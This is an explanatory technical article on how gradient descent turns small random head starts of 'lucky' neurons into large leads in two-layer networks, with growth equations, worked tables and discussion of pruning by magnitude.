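# How gradient descent amplifies lucky neurons over unlucky ones in two-layer networks

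## What are the network, the data and the lucky neurons?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a class label. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Because the starting weights are random, a few of the network's units, called neurons, happen to respond slightly to the pattern that indicates the label, while most do not. In small networks that theorists can analyse from the first training step to the last, training greatly enlarges these differences. The neurons with a good start come to produce most of the output, while the others stay near where they began. Researchers often call the two groups lucky and unlucky neurons.

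### A two-layer network and how it learns

A neuron has a list of weights w, one for each number in its input x. It multiplies each input number by its weight and adds up the products to get the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. This is large when x points in the same direction as w, and zero when the two are at right angles. The neuron then applies a fixed activation function, which usually returns zero for negative values. A two-layer network has one layer of these neurons and a second layer that computes a weighted sum of their outputs.

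With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the network needs only one output, f(x), whose sign is the prediction. The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right, and its size is the margin. A common measure of error for training is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). The loss is about 0.69 when the output is zero, about 0.05 for a correct prediction with margin 3, and about 3 for an equally confident wrong one.

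Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the n training examples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, by a distance that depends on the learning rate η. How much an example contributes to the gradient depends on the size of its loss derivative, 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))). This is 1/2 when the output is zero and about 0.05 when the margin y·f(x) is 3, so examples that the network already classifies correctly by a large margin contribute very little.

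### The data and the network of Cao and colleagues

Real images are too complicated for exact proofs, so theorists invent data in which they know what there is to learn. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) use inputs made of two patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch is yμ, where the label y is 1 or −1 and μ is a fixed vector called the signal. The other patch is the noise ξ, a random vector drawn separately for each example and independent of the label. The patches can appear in either order. The signal patch represents the part of a photograph that shows the object, and the noise patch represents irrelevant background.

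The noise ξ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_p in every direction orthogonal to μ and has no component along μ, so what a neuron picks up from the noise doesn't change its inner product with the signal. In high dimension the length of ξ is almost constant, close to σ_p√d. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the signal divided by this value, ‖μ‖/(σ_p√d). If μ has length 1, σ_p is 0.02 and d is 10,000, the noise patch has length about 2 and the SNR is 0.5.

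A network can fit such data in two ways. It can learn μ, in which case it also classifies every new example correctly, because the data model contains no mislabelled examples. (Cao and colleagues remark that adding some would not change their main message.) Or it can ignore μ and memorise the noise. In 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two independent noise vectors is typically about 0.01, so each training example's noise nearly identifies that example. A network that relies on this noise can get every training label right, but it does no better than guessing on new examples, whose noise is different. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of μ and some multiple of each training example's noise vector ξ to a neuron's weights. Growth along μ is called signal learning, and growth along the training noise is called noise memorisation.

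The network has m neurons for each class, 2m in all. Each neuron takes inner products with both patches using the same weights, as in a convolutional network, where a neuron also goes by the name of filter. Writing j for the class (+1 or −1) and r for the filter's number within the class, the score for class j is

F_j(x) = (1/m) · Σ_r [σ(⟨w_{j,r}, yμ⟩) + σ(⟨w_{j,r}, ξ⟩)],

and the output is f(x) = F₊₁(x) − F₋₁(x). The second layer consists of the factors +1/m and −1/m, which never change. A filter that starts out adding to the score of the positive class does so for good, and the only thing training can alter is what the filter responds to.

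The activation is the polynomial ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z)^q with q above 2. (The standard ReLU is the case q = 1.) The slope of this curve matters for training because it is a factor in the gradient for a filter's weights. With q = 3, an inner product of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.03 and an inner product of 0.2 gives 0.12, so doubling the response quadruples the slope. The standard ReLU has slope 1 at every positive value, so this factor is the same for filters with weak and strong responses. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) uses an activation that is polynomial below a small threshold and linear above it. Near zero, where training starts, its slope still shrinks with the response, and once a neuron responds strongly it behaves like ReLU.

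These choices make exact theorems possible, but they are restrictive. The second layer does not learn, the data contain a single signal, and the proofs need a very large input dimension d. For q = 3, Cao and colleagues require d to grow like m⁴n⁴, leaving out logarithmic factors. With m = 100 filters per class and n = 100 examples, that is on the order of 10¹⁶. The theorems are best read as describing a mechanism in an idealized limit, and experiments are needed to test whether it survives outside that limit.

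### What chance gives each filter

The initial filter entries are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀. Cao and colleagues choose σ₀ small enough that the initial output is close to zero on every example. All examples then start with a loss derivative near 1/2, and none dominates the early gradient.

The alignment of a filter is j·⟨w, μ⟩, the inner product of its weights w with the signal μ, multiplied by the sign j of its class. A filter for the positive class has positive alignment when it leans towards μ, and a filter for the negative class when it leans towards −μ. The initial weights are Gaussian, so the initial alignment is too, with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀‖μ‖. The network therefore starts with 2m alignments drawn from the same distribution.

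In a class with 100 filters, about 50 start with positive alignment. About 16 have an alignment above 1 standard deviation, and two or three are above 2. The largest alignment averages about 2.5 standard deviations and the second largest about 2.15, while the median magnitude is about 0.67. The best filter's alignment is therefore nearly four times that of a typical filter, but only a sixth larger than that of the second-best filter. With q = 3, the slopes differ more than the alignments do. The best filter's slope on the signal is about 14 times that of a filter with a positive alignment of median magnitude, and about 1.36 times that of the second-best filter.

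None of these ratios depends on the starting scale σ₀, because a smaller σ₀ shrinks all alignments by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. Adding filters slowly raises the expected largest alignment, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 filters to 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. Cao and colleagues need only rough bounds for their proof. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest alignment in a class lies between half a standard deviation and √(2·log(8m/δ)) standard deviations. For 100 filters and δ = 0.01, the upper bound is about 4.8 standard deviations.

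The inner product of a filter with a given training example's noise vector ξ is also a Gaussian draw, with standard deviation close to σ₀σ_p√d, so for each of the n noise vectors some filter starts with a strong response by chance. Dividing the typical starting response to the signal by the typical starting response to the noise gives the SNR. When the SNR is below 1, the filters start out responding more to the noise than to the signal. The signal has a compensating advantage, since it appears in all n examples and each noise vector appears in only one.

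### Four meanings of "lucky"

A "lucky" neuron is one whose random start favours a useful pattern, but the exact condition and the number of neurons that meet it vary between papers. Cao and colleagues don't use the word. Their signal-learning theorem tracks the largest signal component in each class, which shows whether at least one filter learns the signal.

Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the broadest and most recent definition in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*. They study a simplified version of Mamba, an architecture that processes a sequence step by step and uses a gate to control what it keeps, with a two-layer ReLU network on top. A neuron is lucky if its starting weights have a positive projection on the feature of a class and its fixed output weight has the sign of that class. By symmetry, half of all neurons are lucky.

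Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) define lucky neurons more strictly in *Joint Edge-Model Sparse Learning Is Provably Efficient for Graph Neural Networks*. Their inputs are noisy copies of L orthogonal patterns, only two of which determine the label. A neuron is lucky if its projection on its class pattern is larger than its projection on every other pattern, at every training step and for any noise up to a fixed size. They prove that when the noise is small and the network is wide, the share of lucky neurons is at least about 1/L. This fits the fact that a random vector is equally likely to have its largest projection on any of the L patterns.

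Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, train a network without labels by having it match two altered copies of the same input. They call a feature lucky for a neuron if the square of the neuron's initial projection onto it meets an absolute threshold of 2.02·σ₀²·log d, where d here is the number of features.

The constant in that last condition comes from the bias, a threshold that the inner product must exceed before a neuron responds. Wen and Li add it partway through training and set it at √(2·log d / d) times the length of the neuron's weight vector. By then the weights lie mostly within the d useful directions, so a typical projection is about 1/√d of that length, and the threshold is √(2·log d) times that projection. A feature whose starting projection is just above this multiple of the typical size can pass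 the threshold, but a typical feature cannot. For 1,000 features, this cutoff is about 3.7 standard deviations. Roughly one neuron-feature pair in 5,000 exceeds it, so fewer than one neuron in five has any lucky feature.

A neuron can therefore be lucky under one definition and unlucky under another. For example, a filter whose alignment with its class signal is 0.3 standard deviations counts as lucky in the Mamba analysis. If there are ten patterns, it almost certainly fails the test of Zhang and colleagues, because at least one of the other nine will nearly always have a larger projection. It is also far below the threshold of Wen and Li. Claims that lucky neurons are rare, or that they make up half of the network, mean little unless they state the definition.

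In Allen-Zhu and Li's work, luck applies to pairs of a class and a feature rather than to neurons. Each of the k classes in their data has two features, either of which usually suffices to recognise the class, such as a car's wheels and its headlights. They show that the random initialisation determines a "lottery winning" set of class-feature pairs. If (car, wheels) is in the set, the trained network will have learnt the wheels but not the headlights. The set contains close to k pairs, so the network learns one of the two features for nearly every class.

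The difference between a lucky neuron and a lucky feature is whether the luck affects the network's errors. Suppose a network has 100 filters. In the model of Cao and colleagues, there is one signal, and the random start determines which filters learn it. A different random start would lead other filters to learn the signal, but the classifier would be much the same. Now suppose the class has two equally strong features, wheels and headlights. Each has its own best-aligned filter, perhaps at 2.7 standard deviations for the wheels and 2.3 for the headlights, and either feature is equally likely to be ahead. A new random start can then change which features the network learns, and therefore which test images it gets wrong.

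### Why the weights have to travel far

For much of the theory of the late 2010s, the lucky neuron would have been a strange object. That theory rests on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Under certain conditions on width and scaling, a network can fit its training data while its weights hardly leave their starting values W₀, because very many neurons each contribute a tiny change. One can then replace the network by its linear approximation around the start,

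f(W, x) ≈ f(W₀, x) + ⟨W − W₀, ∇f(W₀, x)⟩,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The expression is linear in W, so training becomes a well-understood problem with a single valley. But the quantities ∇f(W₀, x), which serve as the network's features, are settled before training begins, and training can only choose how to combine them. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature selection, as opposed to feature learning, in which the features themselves change.

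In the linear approximation, every filter keeps the activation slope it had at the start. A filter with a steep slope on the signal moves faster than one with a shallow slope, but its speed advantage stays constant, whereas it can grow when the slope rises with the alignment. The model of Cao and colleagues is far from linear. If σ₀‖μ‖ is 0.01, q = 3 and there are 100 filters per class, the best filter starts with an alignment of about 0.025. To raise its class score to 1 on its own, it must reach an alignment of about 4.6, the cube root of 100, which is more than 180 times its starting value. No approximation around the starting point holds over such a distance. Cao and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. In the NTK regime the total movement of the weights stays bounded by a constant, while in their analysis it can grow as a power of m.

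Experiments also give reason to doubt that the linear picture describes networks in use. Allen-Zhu and Li trained linearised networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and the best single one classified 76.7% of the test images correctly. Ordinary residual networks, trained in the usual way, averaged between 93.7% and 96.7%. The gap is large, but the ordinary networks were mostly deeper, so it doesn't measure the effect of feature learning alone. Shandirasegaran and colleagues describe a shift in recent theory away from the NTK and towards feature learning. They add that the newer analyses have mainly covered shallow networks, because the non-convex training problem and modern architectures are both hard to analyse.

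## How does a small head start become a large lead?

At the start of training, the best-aligned of 100 filters typically leads the second-best by only about a sixth. The lead widens because better alignment with the signal gives a filter's activation a steeper slope on that signal, which makes the alignment grow faster.

### One step of gradient descent

In the network of Cao and colleagues, a filter w for class j has alignment a = j·⟨w, μ⟩. Its inner product with the signal patch of example i, ⟨w, y_iμ⟩, is a if the label y_i equals j and −a if y_i is the opposite label.

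By the chain rule, the push that example i gives to the filter through its signal patch is a product of several factors. One is the example's loss derivative, written g_i. The second layer contributes j/m, the activation contributes its slope σ′(⟨w, y_iμ⟩), and the patch itself contributes y_iμ. The margin y_i·f(x_i) supplies another factor y_i, and since y_i² = 1 the label cancels out. Every example therefore pushes the filter in the direction jμ, whatever its class. Averaging over the n examples and multiplying by the learning rate η, one step adds to the weights

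(η/(nm)) · Σ_i g_i · σ′(⟨w, y_iμ⟩) · jμ,

plus some multiple of each training example's noise vector. To get the change in alignment, take the inner product of this with jμ. The noise vectors are at right angles to μ and drop out, which leaves

a ← a + (η‖μ‖²/(nm)) · Σ_i g_i · σ′(⟨w, y_iμ⟩).

No term in the sum can be negative, so the alignment never falls.

While the network's outputs are near zero, every g_i is close to 1/2. A filter with positive alignment responds to the signal only in examples of its own class, which make up about half of the training set, and its slope there is q·a^(q−1). The sum is then about (n/2) · (1/2) · q·a^(q−1), and each step adds

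ηq‖μ‖²·|a|^(q−1)/(4m)

to the alignment.

The absolute value covers filters that start aligned with the opposite class's signal. Suppose a filter for the positive class has negative alignment. It responds to −μ, which appears in the negative examples, so it raises the positive score on inputs where that score should be low. Gradient descent shrinks this response by moving the weights towards μ. The correction weakens as the response fades, so when q is above 2 the alignment rises slowly towards zero without crossing it.

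### Solving the growth equation

Write c for the constant ηq‖μ‖²/(4m). When each step changes the alignment only slightly, a differential equation describes the process well:

da/dt = c·a^(q−1),

where t counts steps. Dividing both sides by a^(q−1) and integrating from the starting alignment a₀ gives

1/a(t)^(q−2) = 1/a₀^(q−2) − (q−2)·c·t.

The right-hand side falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at the time

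t* = 1/((q−2)·c·a₀^(q−2)).

As t approaches t*, the alignment in this equation grows without limit. In real training the loss derivative drops before that happens, but t* is still a good estimate of when a filter takes off. t* is inversely proportional to a₀^(q−2), so a filter that starts with half the alignment of another takes twice as long to take off when q = 3 and four times as long when q = 4.

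The best filter's starting alignment is a modest multiple of σ₀‖μ‖. Putting this and the value of c into the formula gives a time of order

m/(η·σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q).

Up to a logarithmic factor, this is the length of the first stage of training in Cao and colleagues' analysis. By the end of that stage, the alignment of at least one filter in each class has grown by 2 or more. By this formula, when q = 3, doubling the length of the signal makes take-off eight times faster, because c, which contains ‖μ‖², quadruples and the starting alignment doubles. Doubling the number of filters roughly doubles the time, since each filter then contributes half as much to the output and receives half the gradient.

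Cao and colleagues only need to show that the leading filter grows fast enough, so they do not solve the equation. They replace the factor a^(q−2) in the growth rate with its starting value, which is smaller than the true value. This gives a lower bound that grows exponentially, which is why their time contains a logarithm. They also allow the classes to be uneven, as long as each has at least a quarter of the examples. Their proof follows the largest alignment in each class and does not show how far the other filters lag behind. Finding that lag requires putting several starting values into the equation.

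### Four filters compared

Let q = 3, with time measured in units that make the growth constant 1. The solution is then a(t) = a₀/(1 − a₀t). Suppose the starting alignments have a standard deviation of 0.01, and consider four filters of the same class. The leader starts at 0.0251, the runner-up at 0.0215, a typical filter with positive alignment at 0.0067, and one with negative alignment at −0.01.

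| Time | Leader | Runner-up | Typical filter | Wrong-way filter | Leader ÷ runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0251 | 0.0215 | 0.0067 | −0.0100 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.0077 | −0.0083 | 1.34 |
| 30 | 0.102 | 0.061 | 0.0084 | −0.0077 | 1.68 |
| 35 | 0.207 | 0.087 | 0.0088 | −0.0074 | 2.38 |
| 38.8 | 1.00 | 0.130 | 0.0091 | −0.0072 | 7.7 |

A head start of 17% has become a lead of nearly eightfold over the runner-up and more than a hundredfold over the typical filter. Most of this lead develops late, and after three quarters of the time the leader is only 1.7 times ahead of the runner-up.

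With q = 3, the reciprocal of every positive alignment falls by exactly 1 per unit of time. It starts at 39.8 for the leader, 46.5 for the runner-up and 149 for the typical filter. The gap of 6.7 between the leader's and runner-up's reciprocals never changes, so the leader's alignment is only slightly larger at first but becomes many times larger as its reciprocal approaches zero. Each doubling of the leader's alignment halves its reciprocal, so it takes half as long as the one before, about 20 units of time for the first and 10 for the second.

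With 100 filters per class, a signal of length 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is about 1,300 steps, and the leader's alignment reaches 1 after about 52,000 steps. An alignment of 1 still adds only 0.01 to the class score, because the network divides by the number of filters, so the assumption that the loss derivative is 1/2 holds almost exactly up to this point. Less than one unit later, the leader's alignment passes 4.6, where it produces a class score of 1 by itself. The runner-up is then at about 0.145, so the lead is more than thirtyfold.

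Without the feedback, as in the linear approximation, where the slopes never change, the leader would need about 1,550 units of time to reach 1, forty times as long as with it. The runner-up would by then be at 0.74, so the lead would be 1.36, the ratio of the two starting slopes.

The outcome depends on the gap between the best two filters, which is random. If the runner-up had started at 0.0249, less than 1% behind, the leader would be only about 1.3 times the runner-up when it reached 1, and the trained network would have two strong filters. Allen-Zhu and Li allow for such near-ties. For each class, they group the neurons whose starting alignment with at least one of the class's two features is within a fraction of order 1/log k of the best neuron's, where k is the number of classes. With high probability, this group has at most a constant times log⁵k members. They prove that a neuron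 outside the group keeps an alignment with both features no larger than the starting scale σ₀, up to logarithmic factors.

The same comparison of take-off times applies when two features differ in strength. If features A and B have growth constants S_A and S_B, the one with the larger value of S·a₀^(q−2) takes off earlier, where a₀ is its starting alignment. So A wins when its starting alignment is more than (S_B/S_A)^(1/(q−2)) times B's. Allen-Zhu and Li define their lottery-winning set by this condition, with a small safety margin to exclude near-ties. They measure strength by the q-th power of a feature's size in the image patches. With q = 4, a feature that is 10% larger in every patch has a growth constant 46% higher, and a rival needs a starting alignment more than 21% larger to beat it. The stronger feature is therefore more likely to win, but it can still lose if the random initialization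 favours its rival by enough.

### The link to the tensor power method

The power method, a way of finding the dominant direction of a matrix, shows the same kind of amplification. It starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and rescales it. In the matrix's eigenvector coordinates, each multiplication scales component i by a fixed factor λ_i, so the component with the largest λ_i comes to dominate. If two components have equal factors, the ratio between them never changes.

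The power method behaves differently on tensors, which generalise matrices to more than two indices. For a fourth-order tensor with orthogonal components, one round replaces each component v_i of the vector by λ_i·v_i³. If all the λ_i are equal, each round cubes the ratio between two components. A ratio of 1.17 becomes 1.59, then 4.0, then 65, and after four rounds it is over 200,000. The iteration therefore picks out whichever component was largest at the start. If the λ_i differ, the starting sizes still matter, but they are weighted by λ_i.

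Gradient descent widens the ratio in the same way but more gradually, because it adds a small multiple of v_i³ to v_i, whereas the power method replaces v_i outright. In the network of Cao and colleagues, the update of the alignment has the power q − 1, so q = 3 corresponds to a third-order tensor and q = 4 to a fourth-order one. The power method compares several directions within one vector, which corresponds to several features competing for one neuron. With a single signal, several neurons compete for one feature instead, but the arithmetic is the same.

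*Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK* (2020) uses this correspondence in a proof that splits the training problem into tensor problems of order zero, two, four and higher. The parts of order zero and two shrink first, and until they are small they mask the effect of the others. After that the fourth-order part governs most neurons, and each step changes a component v_i by approximately the learning rate times a constant for that direction times v_i³. The next stage of the proof analyzes neurons in which one component has grown much larger than the rest. The network uses ReLU neurons, whose slope does not depend on the size of their input, so superlinear growth can come from the structure of the learning problem as well as from a curved activation.

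### How much depends on the activation

In the model with one signal and a fixed second layer, the curve of the activation decides everything. A filter with positive alignment a grows at the relative rate c·a^(q−2), so the logarithm of the ratio between two alignments a₁ and a₂ changes at the rate

c·(a₁^(q−2) − a₂^(q−2)).

When q is above 2 and a₁ is the larger alignment, the difference a₁^(q−2) − a₂^(q−2) is positive and keeps increasing, so the ratio a₁/a₂ grows faster and faster. When q = 2, both powers equal 1 and the difference is zero, so all positive alignments grow exponentially at the same relative rate and the ratio between any two stays constant. When q = 1, the ordinary ReLU, the difference is negative and the ratio shrinks towards 1.

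With ReLU, the slope is 1 for every positive input, so a filter with positive alignment gains the same amount per step whether its alignment is large or small. A filter with negative alignment responds to the signal in the other class's examples, also with slope 1, and its alignment rises just as fast when the classes are the same size. The alignment crosses zero and then continues to grow on the examples of the filter's own class.

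The table shows the four filters from the example when the leader reaches 1, for different values of q and a growth constant of 1.

| Activation | Leader | Runner-up | Typical filter | Wrong-way filter | Leader ÷ runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (q = 1) | 1 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.965 | 1.004 |
| q = 2 | 1 | 0.857 | 0.267 | −0.0003 | 1.17 |
| q = 3 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.0091 | −0.0072 | 7.7 |
| q = 4 | 1 | 0.042 | 0.0070 | −0.0093 | 24 |

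With ReLU, the random start has almost no effect on where the filters end up, and even the filter that began on the wrong side ends within 4% of the leader. With q = 2, the differences between filters are as large at the end as at the beginning. A network with this design concentrates the signal in a few filters only when q is above 2. Any explanation of lucky neurons in ReLU networks therefore has to include something this model leaves out, such as competing features or a second layer that also learns, which a later section covers.

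Gradient descent can also amplify random starting correlations in most neurons rather than in a lucky few. *Random Feature Amplification* (2022) studies inputs that form clusters around four centres, μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂. At the random start, a typical neuron's cosine with a cluster centre is of order 1/√d, about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Gradient descent amplifies these correlations until most neurons with a positive output weight are highly correlated with μ₁ or −μ₁, and most neurons with a negative output weight are highly correlated with μ₂ or −μ₂. The starting weights affect which centre a neuron aligns with, but most neurons end up useful.

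### A ReLU with a soft start

Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed ReLU to combine the selection effect of a polynomial with the behaviour of a ReLU at large inputs. The function is zero for negative inputs, z^q/(q·ϱ^(q−1)) between zero and a threshold ϱ, and z − (1 − 1/q)·ϱ above the threshold. Its slope is (z/ϱ)^(q−1) below the threshold and exactly 1 above it, so the two pieces join without a kink. With q = 4, the value they use in their main text, the slope is 1/8 at half the threshold and 1/64 at a quarter of it.

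The soft start also suppresses clutter. In the paper's data, an image has k² patches, where k is the number of classes, and each patch may contain traces of any feature, up to a size of 1/k^1.5. With 100 classes, that is 10,000 patches with traces of up to 0.001. A linear classifier could pick up a total of 10 from these traces, against a signal of about 1. The soft start raises small inputs to the fourth power, which makes each trace's contribution negligible.

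Below the threshold, alignments follow the superlinear growth equation. Above it, they grow at a constant speed, and the ratio between two filters' alignments stops growing so rapidly. In the earlier example, let q = 4 and the threshold be 0.2, with time scaled so that a filter above the threshold gains 1 per unit. The leader crosses the threshold at time 6.2, when the runner-up is at 0.04. The runner-up crosses at time 8.6, when the leader is at 2.5, more than twelve times as high. If the loss derivative stayed at its starting value, both would then grow at the same speed and the ratio would fall back towards 1.

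So the lead lasts only if the leader fits most of the examples before the runner-up crosses the threshold. This is more likely the further below the threshold the filters start. If both alignments start ten times smaller, the interval between the two crossings is a hundred times longer. The leader could in principle gain 230 in that time, but it will have classified its examples with a wide margin long before then. Allen-Zhu and Li set σ₀ to 1/√k, while their threshold shrinks only like a power of 1/log k. With enough classes, the filters therefore start far below the threshold, in the polynomial region, and the outcome is settled while the activations are still small.

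### What small starting weights contribute

When σ₀ is small, the loss derivatives stay near 1/2 throughout the early phase, so filters of the same class differ only in their slopes. Cao and colleagues show that the loss derivative stays above a fixed positive constant until the leading filter's alignment has grown by 2. This lets them analyse the early growth without tracking how the filters affect one another through the loss.

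A small σ₀ also gives the feedback more time to work, because the filters have further to grow. For q = 3, the leader's advantage on reaching an alignment of 1 equals 1 plus the gap between the two starting reciprocals, and that gap is inversely proportional to σ₀. The same 17% head start produces these results:

| Standard deviation of the starting alignments | Time for the leader to reach 1 | Leader ÷ runner-up at that time |
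|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 38.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.001 | 397 | 68 |

Dividing the starting weights by ten therefore requires about ten times as much training and makes the final lead about ten times larger. With large starting weights, the leading neuron reaches its final size before its ratio to the others has grown much.

The theorems of Cao and colleagues require much smaller starting weights than any of these. Leaving out logarithmic factors, for q = 3 they require σ₀ times the larger of ‖μ‖ and σ_p√d to be between n/√d and 1/(m²n). The upper limit is 10⁻⁶ for 100 filters per class and 100 examples. The two limits are compatible only if d is at least m⁴n⁴, so such small starting weights require the enormous input dimension in their conditions. At a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, the growth equation turns a 17% head start into a lead of about 67,000, which is why the theorem can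 treat the early phase so cleanly. Networks with ordinary starting weights and a few thousand input dimensions have much less growing to do, so the equation predicts weaker selection in them.

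## Why do the other neurons stall, and can they be removed?

In the four-filter example with q = 3, the leading filter takes off after about 40 units of time. The runner-up would need 46.5, but it never takes off. Several mechanisms can hold a neuron back like this, and which ones operate depends on the activation, the loss and the data.

### The leaders use up the gradient

The loss derivative, which scales every push on a filter, falls from 0.5 at margin 0 to about 0.007 at margin 5. In the network of Cao and colleagues with 100 filters per class, the leader produces a margin of 5 by itself once its alignment reaches 7.9. The push on every filter in its class is then about 75 times weaker than it would be if the loss derivative were still 0.5.

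The leader and the runner-up respond to the same examples, and those examples all have nearly the same margin, so the weaker push slows both filters by the same factor. Their alignments pass through the same values as before, only later. The reciprocals of the two alignments therefore still fall at the same rate, and the gap between them stays at 6.7. Because the leader's alignment stays finite, its reciprocal approaches zero but never reaches it. The runner-up's reciprocal therefore stays above 6.7, and its alignment stays below 0.15, however long training lasts. The typical filter, which started at 0.0067, never gets past 0.0092. When the leader contributes 5 to the class score, the runner-up contributes about 0.00003.

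The falling loss derivative makes an existing lead permanent but does not create one. With a plain ReLU and the same data, all filters gain alignment at the same speed, so they slow down together at nearly the same value. The argument also requires the leaders to fit all the examples, because an example they don't fit keeps a large loss derivative and continues to update any neuron that responds to it.

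Cao and colleagues treat this part of training as a second stage, which begins when the leading filter has learnt the signal. They prove that the training loss then falls to any chosen level ε in a number of steps that grows like 1/ε, while the filters' noise components stay at about their starting scale. They measure progress against a reference network in which every filter has learnt the signal equally well, so their proof doesn't show how much each filter contributes.

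### Filters that start on the wrong side

Under the polynomial ReLU, a filter with negative alignment moves slowly towards zero without crossing it. With q = 3, an alignment that starts at −b₀ is −b₀/(1 + b₀t) after t units of time. It takes 1/b₀ units to cover half the distance to zero and another 2/b₀ to cover half of what remains.

A filter that starts at −0.01 would take 100 units of time to halve in size. It shrinks for only about 40, because by then the other class's leader has fitted the examples that were pushing it toward zero. It ends near −0.007 and adds a few billionths to the wrong class's score, so it is neither harmful nor useful.

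With a plain ReLU, such a filter does cross zero and then learns its own class's signal. This happens only because the two signals in the model of Cao and colleagues are μ and −μ, so a filter that stops responding to one starts responding to the other. If the two classes have orthogonal patterns, losing the response to one does not help the filter respond to the other.

### Patterns that both classes share

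For a plain ReLU neuron early in training, when all loss derivatives are about equal, the push on the weights w is proportional to

G(w, b) = E[ y · x · 1(⟨w, x⟩ > b) ],

the average of y·x over the data, counting only the inputs that exceed the neuron's threshold b. Shi, Wei and Liang (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning*, call this the simplified gradient vector and build a general theory of two-layer networks on it.

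Suppose a neuron responds to a pattern that has nothing to do with the label, such as blue sky in photographs of cars and boats. Examples from one class push the neuron towards the pattern, and examples from the other push it away. With unlimited data the two pushes cancel. If 3,000 of 10,000 examples contain the pattern, one class typically has about 55 more of them than the other by chance, which gives a net push of 55/10,000, or 0.0055. A pattern that appears in all 5,000 positive examples and no negative ones gives a push of 0.5, about 90 times as strong. The net push from an irrelevant pattern shrinks like one over the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times weaker.

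A ReLU neuron that responds to none of the training examples receives no gradient. Its response depends only on its own weights and the inputs, so changes in the other neurons cannot make it respond. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, which has L orthogonal patterns, a neuron starts out silent if its projections on all L patterns are negative. They calculate that this has probability 2^(−L), or about one in a thousand for ten patterns. In the model of Cao and colleagues, no filter starts out silent, because every filter responds to either μ or −μ.

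### Lucky and unlucky neurons in a graph network

Zhang and colleagues (2023) work out the effect of cancellation in most detail. They study a graph neural network, which classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, from the features of each node and its neighbours. A node is positive if it or a neighbour carries the pattern p₊, and negative if it or a neighbour carries p₋. No node has both in its neighbourhood. The other L − 2 of the L patterns are equally common around positive and negative nodes.

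The network has K ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes its response to the node and to every neighbour, and passes on only the largest one:

g(v) = (1/K) · Σ_k b_k · max_n ReLU(⟨w_k, x_n⟩),

where n runs over the node v and its neighbours, and b_k is +1 or −1 and never changes. To save computation, each training step uses only r sampled neighbours per node. The probability that this sample includes the class pattern is at least α.

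The training loss is −y·g(v), averaged over the labelled nodes. Its derivative with respect to g(v) has the same size for every example and never shrinks, so the leading neurons cannot reduce the gradient that the others receive. The ReLU has a constant slope when active, so an early lead does not make a neuron grow faster, as it does in the growth equation. Any gap between neurons must therefore come from differences in the patterns they respond to.

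Take a lucky neuron with b_k = +1, which by definition has its largest projection on p₊. Whenever p₊ is in the sampled neighbourhood of a positive node, it produces the neuron's largest response, and the node pushes the neuron towards p₊. Negative nodes never have p₊ nearby, so they cannot push it back. Zhang and colleagues prove that after t steps with learning rate c, the neuron's projection on p₊ is at least

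c · (α − σ·√((1 + r²)/|D|)) · t,

where σ is the maximum length of the noise and |D| is the number of labelled nodes. Along a pattern unrelated to the label, the pushes from the two classes nearly cancel, and the projection grows by at most

c · (1 + σ) · √((1 + r²)/|D|) · t.

Both expressions leave out logarithmic factors. The factor 1 + r² arises because nodes share neighbours, so the labelled examples are not independent.

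An unlucky neuron's projection on some other pattern is at least as large as its projection on p₊, apart from noise. If that pattern is unrelated to the label, the neuron's projection on it grows slowly, and the projection on p₊ must stay below it for as long as the neuron stays unlucky. If the pattern is p₋, gradient descent pushes the neuron away from it until the neuron no longer responds to it. With enough data, lucky neurons stay lucky, and unlucky ones can become lucky later.

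Lucky neurons also develop longer weight vectors than unlucky ones. A lucky neuron's weight vector is at least as long as its projection on p₊. An unlucky neuron's is at most about L times the slow bound, since it can grow slightly along every pattern. With ten patterns, five sampled neighbours, α = 0.5, σ = 0.02 and 100,000 labelled nodes, a lucky neuron gains about 0.5c per step along p₊. An unlucky neuron gains at most 0.016c per step along each irrelevant pattern, or 0.16c in total. With 10,000 labelled nodes, the limit on the total would be 0.52c, so the bounds would no longer guarantee that lucky neurons have longer weight vectors.

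In a network with K neurons, L patterns and noise level σ, at least a fraction (1 − 1/√K − Lσ)/L of the neurons are lucky. For ten patterns, 10,000 neurons and σ = 0.02, that is 7.9%, compared with 10% in a very wide network without noise. The bound is positive only if σ is smaller than 1/L, so the theory allows less noise as the number of patterns grows.

### Pruning by magnitude

If the useful neurons have the longest weight vectors, one can find the others by measuring lengths. Zhang and colleagues analyse a procedure that trains the network for a few steps, removes the fraction β of neurons with the shortest weight vectors, resets the remaining neurons to their initial weights, and trains them again. About 1/L of the neurons are lucky, and they all have longer weight vectors than the rest, so the procedure removes no lucky neurons as long as β is at most 1 − 1/L.

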